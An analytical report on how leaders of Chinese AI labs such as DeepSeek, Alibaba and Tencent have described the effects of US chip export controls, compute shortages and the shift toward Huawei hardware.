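# What Chinese AI lab leaders have said about US export controls and compute scarcity

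## The US chip rules and the Chinese companies they affect

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and it usually refuses licences for the most advanced ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, says in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that they are meant to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance. In practice the controls affect every Chinese company that builds large AI models. The heads of those companies have talked to journalists and investors about the resulting shortage since 2023. Their remarks are relevant to an ongoing debate in Washington about whether the controls slow Chinese AI or mainly push China to make its own chips.

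### Why a shortage of chips matters

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or GPU, is a processor that does many simple multiplications at once. Most of the AI chips used by leading developers come from the American company Nvidia. Training, the process that makes a model, takes far more arithmetic than one chip can do in a useful time, so developers spread it over hundreds or thousands of chips. After each small step, the chips must exchange partial results before they can start the next. If the links between them are slow, the chips sit idle, so a limit on link speed can slow training even if the chips themselves are fast.

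Inference, meaning running the finished model for users, takes less computing power per request than training does. But a large model often doesn't fit on one chip, and each new customer adds to the load. Training and inference share a company's compute, its total computing capacity, so a developer with a popular product has less left to train the next model.

Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution who testified to a US House committee in April, described how Chinese developers get by with less computing power by relying on "mixture-of-experts" designs. In these, only some of a model's adjustable numbers, its active parameters, are used to process a given piece of text, which reduces the computation needed. Developers also store the numbers less precisely, which makes the model smaller. American companies use the same techniques, but Chan thinks they are more central to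 Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

The necessity is partly financial, though, which talk about chips tends to obscure. A Chinese start-up allowed to buy as many Nvidia chips as it wanted would still have trouble paying for them. Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, by Chan's figures, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Switching from Nvidia's chips to another maker's is hard because developers write most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A company that switches has to rewrite and retune its code. In *DeepSeek*, written testimony to the House science committee, Allen (2025) judged that moving all of DeepSeek's work from CUDA to Huawei's equivalent would probably take several years. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, a 2026 chip, has since lowered this barrier somewhat because its design is closer to CUDA. But training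 on Chinese chips usually takes more time and engineering, the analyst Poe Zhao told AFP in a November 2026 report carried by China Money Network.

### From the first controls to the H200

The rule of 7 October 2022 set two limits, one on a chip's processing power and one on the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 and upcoming H100 exceeded both. US officials told Allen that they had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and had assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip within the limits. Instead, Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s, which lowered their link speed below the threshold without reducing their processing power. It could legally sell the resulting chip, the A800, in China. The H800, a weakened H100, followed.

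Officials understood by December 2022 that this had undone much of the policy, but they did not act until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion that year and included a very large number of A800s and H800s. The October 2023 rule changed the thresholds and ended legal sales of both chips. It took effect on 17 November, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rule did not affect chips already in Chinese data centres, and some of those chips were later used to train well-known models.

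From November 2023 a seller also needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes how the Commerce Department restated this rule in May 2026, apparently because some sellers had come to doubt it. Remote access stayed legal because the Chinese company never took possession of a chip. A Chinese developer could, for example, rent time on chips that a Malaysian company owned.

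Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had much less processing power than the H800, but its fast memory suited it to inference. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and sales stopped. In July the administration promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue.

After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump made a bigger concession, saying that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a full-strength Hopper-generation chip that is far better for training than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships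 to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, stayed off limits.

The US government also takes 25%, which Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), describes as a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the tariff applies to eligible chips when they enter the United States on their way to China.

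EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that House committee records list licences granted between December 2025 and May 2026 for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but mark them as not shipped. Some shipped later, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping them.

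### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Washington had meanwhile turned its attention to the chips that Chinese companies rented. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally used Nvidia chips abroad. The release of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, had drawn attention to the practice. On 16 November the Commerce Department filed the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later.

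Under the rule, a supplier now needs a licence to export or transfer an advanced chip if it knows that the chip is going to a data centre that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a Chinese company. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and the same restriction covers Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials will review applications case by case. An operator that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later takes on a large Chinese client. Operators that were serving such clients before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

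The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant amount of computing power as 12 million units of "total processing performance", in one data centre or in several linked ones. That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 scores roughly 15,800 on Nvidia's published speeds, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. The final pretraining run of DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. A client just under the threshold, with chips of about that speed, would need five months to repeat it. Clients can therefore still do small and medium-sized work abroad without a licence, but they probably can't train a 2026 flagship model there without one.

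A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if their suppliers report the sales. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social-media user sees next, are exempt from the remote-access control. This exemption matters a good deal to China's internet companies. The rule also does not apply within the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad.

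The amount of compute at stake is uncertain, since nobody publishes a count. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies (Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back*, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected before the rule that overseas capacity within Chinese companies' reach would grow from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The same work, cited in ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), put the overseas share at about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. The two estimates are only loosely comparable, but if both are roughly right, rented overseas capacity was on course to supply about a third of the growth in China's AI compute in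 2027.

The first effects showed within days. Tencent and Alibaba warned investors, and bankers paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list.

### Beijing's own limits

China's government condemned the rule at once but has been slower to act. A foreign ministry spokesman called it "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Beijing extended a pause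 on its own export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, and is waiting to see how strictly the US enforces the rule.

But Beijing also restricts imports of Nvidia chips. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In July, officials had reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should favour Chinese processors for inference.

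The H200 chips in Hong Kong complicate any complaint about American controls, because by the autumn of 2026 the permission they lacked was China's. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so these chips amount to more than half of the overseas capacity that the Institute for Progress projected for the end of that year. The head of a Chinese company can safely blame Washington for a shortage, but blaming Beijing is riskier, so silence about China's import limits is only weak evidence that they don't hurt.

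Beijing is counting on domestic chips to fill the gap. They made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, with about half of that from Huawei, according to figures Chan cites from the research firm IDC. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had 90% or more of the market. The bottleneck is manufacturing, because US-led restrictions keep SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from getting the best chipmaking machines. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that Huawei's flagship AI data centre has about 7% of the compute of the largest American one.

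Smuggling supplies some of the rest. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year before, and more than 20 million for one with Blackwell chips. Nanos and colleagues believe that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Their public evidence consists of mismatched trade statistics, in a customs category that also covers ordinary servers, and average prices that look too high for anything but AI hardware. I think this evidence makes large-scale smuggling likely but not certain, and their total could be well off.

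### The companies and the people who speak for them

The shortage affects some companies more than others. Alibaba and Tencent own data centres and can ration their computing capacity among their own products. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent capacity from these rivals, so the Maybank analyst considers them the most exposed. Zhipu has faced a further restriction since January 2025, when the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which lists organisations that may not receive US technology without a licence.

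| Company | Known for | Speaker | Role at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 and R1 models; grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer | Liang Wenfeng | Founder and chief executive |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud services; Qwen models, Zhenwu chips | Eddie Wu | Chief executive |
| Tencent | WeChat; Hunyuan models | Martin Lau | President |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi models | Yang Zhilin | Founder and chief executive |
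| Zhipu (Z.ai abroad) | GLM models | Tang Jie; Zhang Peng | Founder and chief scientist; chief executive |
| MiniMax | Text, speech and video models | Yan Junjie | Founder and chief executive |

What these people say depends partly on where they say it. Companies have the strongest reason to be accurate in stock-market filings, because directors can be held liable for false statements. For the same reason, lawyers draft the filings and list every risk they can think of, so a warning about chips in a prospectus shows that the risk is real but not how much it worries anyone. Executives on earnings calls must also avoid misleading investors, but they have more freedom when making forecasts, and a chip shortage is a convenient explanation for spending that falls short of a target. Speakers in interviews and on conference panels risk only their reputation if a claim proves wrong. Founders tend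 to be franker there, but they also tend to be recruiting or raising money. Leaked transcripts may be the most candid source because the speaker was not addressing the public, but someone else chose to release them and the wording may not be exact.

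## Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng seldom speaks in public. By January 2025 he had given two media interviews, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile carried by Fidelity. The fullest later account of his views is a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, which he has never confirmed. In the first interview he talked at length about chips without mentioning Washington. At the investor meeting he reportedly blamed a lack of compute for the entire gap between Chinese and American AI.

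### Chips from before the controls

The first interview was in May 2023, seven months after the first US chip rule and just after Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, had set up DeepSeek. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Yu (2023) asked Liang why a fund had stockpiled about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. At most five companies in China then owned more than 10,000 GPUs.

Liang said High-Flyer had built up its chips gradually. It went from a single chip to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, then spent about 1 billion yuan on Firefly II, the 2021 cluster that held the A100s. He said the main reason was curiosity about what AI could do, since trading alone would have needed only a few chips. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had convinced him that progress would take a lot of compute.

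Liang didn't mention export controls, and they can't have been the original reason for the cluster, because High-Flyer began building it a year before they were introduced. But the October 2022 rule made High-Flyer's stockpile of A100s much more valuable, because competitors could no longer legally buy the chips. In 2023, Liang was worried about money. The venture capital firms he had talked to wanted products and a quick exit, so DeepSeek would have to rely on High-Flyer's research budget.

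### "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem"

Yu interviewed him again fourteen months later, just after DeepSeek's V2 model had set off a price war among Chinese developers. She asked whether he planned to raise money, and he replied that he had no such plans in the short term. Money had never been DeepSeek's problem, he told her, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to the newsletter ChinaTalk's translation, *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. He brought up the controls himself, and this is his clearest on-the-record statement about them.

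In the same interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers might need four times as much compute as the best foreign developers to reach the same performance. Weaker model designs and training methods might double the compute they needed. They might also need twice as much data, because their models learned only half as much from each piece of text, and training on twice the data takes twice the compute.

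He offered no measurements for either factor. The estimate is about know-how, which export controls don't directly affect, so a Chinese developer with unlimited Nvidia chips would still have needed four times the compute. But a chip shortage multiplies the effect of inefficiency. A developer that is four times less efficient and has a quarter of its rival's chips can do only a sixteenth as much useful training. That gave DeepSeek a strong reason to work on efficiency, the one factor it could change by itself.

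Liang was more pessimistic about Chinese chips. He attributed Nvidia's lead to a whole Western community of researchers and companies that could foresee the next generation of technology and plan for it. He said Chinese chip designers had no such community and worked from second-hand information. On this view, chip designers need a leading AI developer nearby to explain what the next models will require.

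### Getting more out of each chip

DeepSeek had already made two changes to the standard model design. The first saves memory. As a model generates text, it stores a set of numbers for every earlier word or word fragment so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new one. With long texts and many users, these numbers fill the chip's memory. DeepSeek's "multi-head latent attention" stores a compressed version and expands it when needed, so one chip can serve more people. According to Yu's 2024 article, this cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount.

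The other change was DeepSeek's own version of the mixture-of-experts design. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each word fragment.

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes a cluster of 2,048 of the weakened H800s. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which is about 57 days on a cluster of that size. The report prices each chip-hour at $2, which gives the famous total of $5.576 million.

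That sum is an estimate of the cost of renting the chips for one successful run. As Allen told Congress, it leaves out the hundreds of earlier experiments and the compute for serving users afterwards. It also leaves out salaries and the price of owning a cluster. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had together spent $1.63 billion on servers, almost 300 times as much. The two figures are compatible, but only the larger one indicates what a competitor would have to spend to reach DeepSeek's position.

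V3 doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about export controls. It showed that good engineering could make up for much of the H800's handicap, but the H800 existed because of the gap in the first rule. Allen judged that DeepSeek's January 2025 models were about as good as the best American models of the previous summer, which put the company roughly half a year behind.

### The leaked investor meeting

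On 20 May 2026, Liang spoke to investors for about four hours during DeepSeek's first outside funding round. Versions of what he told them spread online in July, but neither he nor the company has confirmed any of them. The meeting almost certainly took place, because *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026) had already mentioned a "four-hour meeting" in June. In *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, Fan and Li (2026) reported for Bloomberg that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round partly because the posts had frustrated Liang. This makes the posted text more likely to be broadly genuine, although a distorted version might have annoyed him just as much.

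The details need more caution because the versions differ. One on the Chinese business site 36Kr gets the size of the funding round wrong by a factor of ten. According to an article translated by Sinocism (2026), the round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang. Zhang gives the same amounts in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, which summarises minutes that the business news service Yicai had seen. Some remarks appear only in longer versions, such as the one from Tencent Tech that Wu uses as the basis for *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*.

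According to the minutes, Liang told investors that every difference between China and the United States in talent, models and applications comes down to compute. He said compute was short because Chinese companies can't buy the best chips and because they invest less. In 2024 he had said money was not a problem, but now he was asking investors for it, and they had a reason to like the idea that more capital would close the gap.

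He wasn't consistent about this claim even within the meeting. Asked about the examples that human experts write and label to improve a model after initial training, he said that American companies had simply started earlier. DeepSeek was expanding this work as fast as it could and wasn't limited by money or chips, according to the questions and answers that Momentum Asia published. Yet in another answer he complained that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much labelling as its American rivals. About half of its core researchers were doing the labelling. So compute may well be the largest gap, but "every difference" is an exaggeration.

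**Lag behind the US, with a twentieth of the compute**  
In Wu's version, Liang puts the lag at six to twelve months, twelve to eighteen months and two years in quick succession. Yicai's minutes give twelve to eighteen months. He aimed to cut it to three to six months while still using only a fraction of American compute.

Liang estimated in 2024 that DeepSeek needed four times the compute to match the leaders' performance, but his 2026 figure was a twentieth. The figures differ probably in part because DeepSeek had become more efficient, but also because the 2026 figure was for reaching the leaders' level a year or more after them. By then other people have published many of the methods, and everybody needs less compute for the same result. The 2026 figure therefore doesn't imply that a company could lead with so little compute.

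If the delay given in the minutes is accurate, DeepSeek has fallen further behind since early 2025, when Allen estimated the delay at half a year. This is weak evidence because the two estimates came from different people using different standards, but the change is in the direction Liang's argument predicts.

The minutes put DeepSeek's compute at the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's January 2025 estimate, which Allen cites: 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and the old 10,000 A100s. The H20 is slow, so by Nvidia's published speeds these chips together equal only about 28,000 H100s. But DeepSeek would have owned them more than a year before the meeting, when by Liang's account it had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 H-series chips. SemiAnalysis also counted High-Flyer's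 chips, which may explain some of the difference; otherwise, one of the two figures is wrong.

In Wu's version, Liang said that his procurement department would have done extremely well if it spent 20 billion yuan in 2026, because chips were scarce and he refused to pay extreme prices. Yicai doesn't report this remark. At October's asking prices in mainland China, that money would buy about 27,000 H200s, more than the whole stock he described. The bottleneck he described was supply, as in 2024, although the company now also needed capital.

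Liang said that he chooses a model's size based on the resources he has, not on what he thinks would be enough. He added that Silicon Valley might be approaching the limits of larger models, but China was nowhere near them. He said the largest American models had roughly 800 billion active parameters, while the best Chinese ones had tens of billions. He told investors that DeepSeek couldn't train a model as large as the American ones even if it spent the entire funding round on compute.

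A rough calculation supports him. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. Going from V3's 37 billion active parameters to 800 billion multiplies compute by about 22. A common rule of thumb is to increase the text in the same proportion, which brings the total to around 470 times V3's compute, or 1.3 billion chip-hours. Fifty billion yuan would buy about 67,000 H200s at October prices, and the run would take them more than two years. With only as much text as V3 had, the same chips could finish in under six weeks, but the model would probably be undertrained for its size. American developers don't publish these numbers, so the 800 billion figure is a guess.

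### The move to Huawei

In 2024 Liang complained that Chinese chips lacked a technical community. Two years later he reportedly expected it to be clear within a year that the chips' software was no longer a problem. He partly credited the export controls. In Wu's version, he said switching to Chinese chips would be hard if DeepSeek could buy Nvidia's normally, but companies that can't buy Nvidia's have to use Chinese ones. He also thought AI had made Nvidia's CUDA platform easier to replace, because AI can now write much of the code for a rival chip.

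DeepSeek has done much of this work itself. It uses TileLang, a programming language that lets an engineer describe a calculation at a fairly high level, which a compiler then turns into instructions for a particular chip. According to the minutes, the loss of performance is only 1% to 2%. In Wu's version, Liang also says that V3 already ran on TileLang and barely depended on Nvidia's software. That can't be right for the original V3, since DeepSeek's own report describes custom instructions in PTX, Nvidia's low-level language. Liang may have meant a later version.

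On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend support for TileLang and several of its other software libraries. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe a trade in which Huawei supplies hardware that DeepSeek can't get elsewhere, and DeepSeek supplies the demanding models and the engineers that Huawei needs to improve its chips. This is close to the arrangement that Liang said in 2024 was missing. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

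Liang reportedly told investors that four Huawei chips equal one from Nvidia, but also that Huawei's 950 SuperPod matches Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price. Both can be true, because a SuperPod links far more chips. People who work with the hardware were less enthusiastic at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. They put Huawei about two generations behind, and one described its chips as "less than H100", according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). By published speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, an Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100 and somewhat under a quarter as fast as a Blackwell B200, which fits both descriptions. Liang's four-to-one ratio is therefore reasonable if he meant Blackwell.

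The ratio also undermines Liang's claim that production capacity is the only problem left. If each chip does a quarter of the work, Huawei has to make four times as many, in factories that are already full. Shan and Patel add that only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks for the Ascend 950 meet the target specification, so Huawei sells the rest in lower-spec versions. Liang expected capacity to hold DeepSeek back through 2028 but probably not in five years' time. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which summarises the leaked minutes. If each provides half the compute of an H100, they would add about 40% to the compute Liang described.

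Running finished models on these chips now seems to work. On 1 December DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software that serves its models to users, and said the software was already handling heavy traffic for the V4.1-Flash model on Ascend 950s. Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that DeepSeek put its revenue at 118 yuan ($17.60) per chip per hour at off-peak prices. Graylin had argued in July that linking many weak chips does little to lower the cost of inference. DeepSeek's revenue figure doesn't show whether that is true, because it leaves out the cost of buying and powering the machines.

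Training is less advanced. Citing a local government post, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that a team from Huawei and several Shenzhen institutes used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips in June to post-train V4-Pro, DeepSeek's largest model. Post-training refines an existing model. Updating all 1.6 trillion of V4-Pro's parameters was a serious test of the links between chips, but it is still far from building such a model from scratch.

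DeepSeek reportedly plans to train on Chinese chips next. Liang told investors that this was a major priority and that he expected Huawei's training chips from the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's report that the next flagship model would be the first big attempt. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, gives 2027 as the target year. The investors in May seem to have had doubts, since they asked more about training on Chinese chips than about any other subject, according to ChinaTalk.

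### Which Nvidia chips does DeepSeek use?

The most sensitive remark in the minutes concerns Nvidia. Liang reportedly said that China's big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". ChinaTalk interpreted this to mean that he was buying from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. If the quotation is accurate, Liang came close to admitting that DeepSeek gets chips in breach of US rules. But the phrase is translated from an unconfirmed document and doesn't specify which chips or how many.

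Similar accusations go back to the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, alleged on CNBC that DeepSeek had more advanced Nvidia chips than the controls allowed, as Fortune (2025) reported. He offered no proof. Allen pointed out that DeepSeek's own statements can't clear it, because Nvidia could never legally sell the H100 to Chinese companies, and a developer that admitted training on H100s would be confessing to something illegal under US law.

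V3's design is better evidence than DeepSeek's word that the model was trained on H800s. Allen cites the analyst Ben Thompson's observation that many of V3's engineering tricks make sense only for a developer struggling with slow links between chips, the H800's particular weakness. A company with plenty of H100s would have had little reason to use these tricks. DeepSeek therefore probably did train V3 on H800s, though this doesn't show what other chips it owned.

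In December 2025 The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. Intermediaries had supposedly installed the chips in data centres in countries where they were legal, waited for the inspections, then taken the servers apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and thought it far-fetched, but would pursue any tip. Nvidia had an interest in denying the report, since proof of smuggling on that scale would have strengthened the case for tighter rules.

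It is still unclear which chips trained V4. TechNode reported that DeepSeek has used Ascends mainly for inference, which suggests that it trained V4 on Nvidia chips. The chips that Liang said had arrived in the spring of 2026 probably came too late to be used for much of the training, because the Shenzhen team was already post-training the finished model by early June.

Besides the Ascend 950, DeepInfer supports a class of Nvidia chip that Chu gives as "SM100", Nvidia's label for Blackwell data-centre chips. Engineers can hardly tune software for heavy traffic on chips they have never used, so DeepSeek very probably had access to Blackwells somewhere. It may have rented them abroad rather than used smuggled ones. Graylin found in Shanghai that leading Chinese developers still did most of their frontier training on Blackwell-class chips through partners abroad, and renting them was legal until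 November 2026. If DeepSeek rents enough of them this way, the data centre's operator will soon need a licence to keep serving it.

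## Alibaba, Tencent and other large internet companies

Alibaba and Tencent use compute themselves and rent it to other companies, so a chip shortage slows their model development and costs them cloud revenue. Their executives mostly discuss the problem on quarterly earnings calls. Until 2025, Tencent's president told investors that the controls mainly affected its cloud business. In November 2026, he said the controls would probably delay Tencent's next model. A day later, Alibaba's chief executive warned of slower growth and fewer data centres.

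### Alibaba's cloud business, 2023 to 2025

In November 2023, a month after the US tightened its chip export rules, Alibaba cancelled a plan to turn its cloud division into a separate listed company. It told shareholders that the new rules might prevent the division from offering some services and fulfilling existing contracts. The rules were probably not the only reason. Eddie Wu, who had become chief executive two months earlier, had inherited the plan from his predecessor and may have found it easier to blame a foreign regulation than to say he had changed his mind.

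In April 2024, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said Chinese AI developers were possibly two years behind the leading American ones. He was speaking on a podcast hosted by Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Tsai said US export controls had hurt Alibaba's cloud business, but that Chinese companies had enough chips in stock to keep training models for another 12 to 18 months. He expected China to make its own advanced chips in the long run.

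In November 2025, a month after those eighteen months ended, Wu told analysts on an earnings call that Alibaba couldn't install servers as fast as customers' orders were growing, and that its three-year, 380-billion-yuan investment plan might not be enough. The timing fits Tsai's forecast, but it is weak evidence that export controls caused the shortage. Microsoft, which could buy any chip Nvidia sold, also told its shareholders in 2025 that it couldn't meet demand for cloud computing.

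### Tencent's stockpile

On Tencent's third-quarter 2023 earnings call, an analyst asked President Martin Lau how the October 2023 rule would affect the company's AI plans. Lau replied that Tencent had been the first company to order the H800 and now had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China. He said this was enough to develop its Hunyuan model "for at least a couple more generations", according to The Jakarta Post's *Tencent says has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but seeking to buy domestic* (2023). But he expected the rule to hurt Tencent's cloud business, because the company would have fewer chips to rent out. To save its best chips for training, Tencent would try to move inference to weaker ones and look for Chinese suppliers.

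Lau was still confident in May 2025, a month after the US stopped sales of the H20. In Tencent's *TCEHY Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he ranked the uses of the company's chips. Advertising and content recommendation came first because they earned money immediately. Training language models came next, and he thought Tencent had enough high-end chips for "a few more generations". He reasoned that the industry had begun to move away from the American belief in ever-larger training clusters. He told analysts that smaller clusters could now produce good results, partly because post-training needs less hardware.

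The greatest need was for inference, especially for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Lau saw plenty of room to use chips more efficiently there. Software that made inference twice as efficient would have the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Tencent could also build small models for simple tasks and run some of them on other chips it could legally buy. He would rather spend time on software than buy GPUs regardless of price.

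These reassurances are hard to test because a "generation" has no fixed length and chips don't get used up. An H800 bought in 2023 still works in 2026, but it becomes less useful as models grow and competitors get faster hardware. Lau's view of training also differs from that of Liang, who reportedly argued to investors a year later for larger models.

In November 2025 Tencent's position looked much the same. Sun reported in TMTPost, a Chinese business site, that Lau told analysts Tencent had enough GPUs for its own use but that the shortage was holding back cloud revenue. Capital spending had fallen by 31.9% from the previous quarter. Tencent would probably have spent more if it believed the shortage was hurting its models and could find chips to buy, so the fall suggests either that Lau meant what he said or that supply was very tight.

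### The AGI-Next summit

The researchers who built these companies' models were less reassuring. On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tencent, joined him on a panel.

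Lin estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much compute as China. He thought how companies used it also mattered. He said OpenAI and its American competitors put a huge amount into research on next-generation models, whereas at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). He estimated at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within three to five years.

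The upper end of Lin's range looks too high for total compute. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) cites a tracker that puts about 70% of the world's AI compute in the United States and 10% in China, a ratio of seven to one. These figures come from a summary of a television broadcast and may leave out the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

But the gap in research compute could well be larger. Suppose an American developer has seven times the compute of a Chinese one and uses half of it for research. If the Chinese developer can spare only a fifth of its own, the American one has 17.5 times as much for research. These shares are invented, but they show how Lin's estimate could be about right for the compute he cared about most.

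Lin also saw an advantage in scarcity, arguing that it forces developers to redesign their algorithms and computing systems together. Developers with plenty of GPUs have little reason to do this, he said, and waste some of them on training runs that lead nowhere. He wondered whether a company could go further and design its next model and its next chip at the same time. Alibaba was one of the few companies in China that could try this, because it had a chip design unit, T-Head.

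Yao was more hopeful. He thought that once somebody had shown a method to work, Chinese teams could reproduce it within months and sometimes improve on it, as Chinese manufacturers had done with electric cars. He also pointed to China's plentiful electricity and its skill at building infrastructure. He named two obstacles in hardware. One was chip production, especially lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The other was the software that developers need to use Chinese chips.

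Yao thought better hardware would not be enough, because too few people in China were willing to bet on an unproven idea. He believed researchers preferred problems like pretraining, which are difficult but already solved, and that American companies were readier to pay for business software. When the moderator asked which company was most likely to introduce the next major approach to AI, Yao chose OpenAI, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026). His optimism was therefore mostly about catching up. Although Yao was known as the panel's optimist and Lin as its pessimist, they disagreed less about who would lead than those reputations suggest.

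### Were the speakers lobbying Beijing?

A day after the summit, Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) cited an unnamed China technology analyst who suggested that the speakers were trying to persuade Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200.

The timing makes this plausible. The American rule permitting H200 sales came out five days after the summit, and Chinese companies then needed their own government's approval. They couldn't easily ask for it in public, but they could speak at a university in the capital about how short of compute they were and let officials draw the conclusion.

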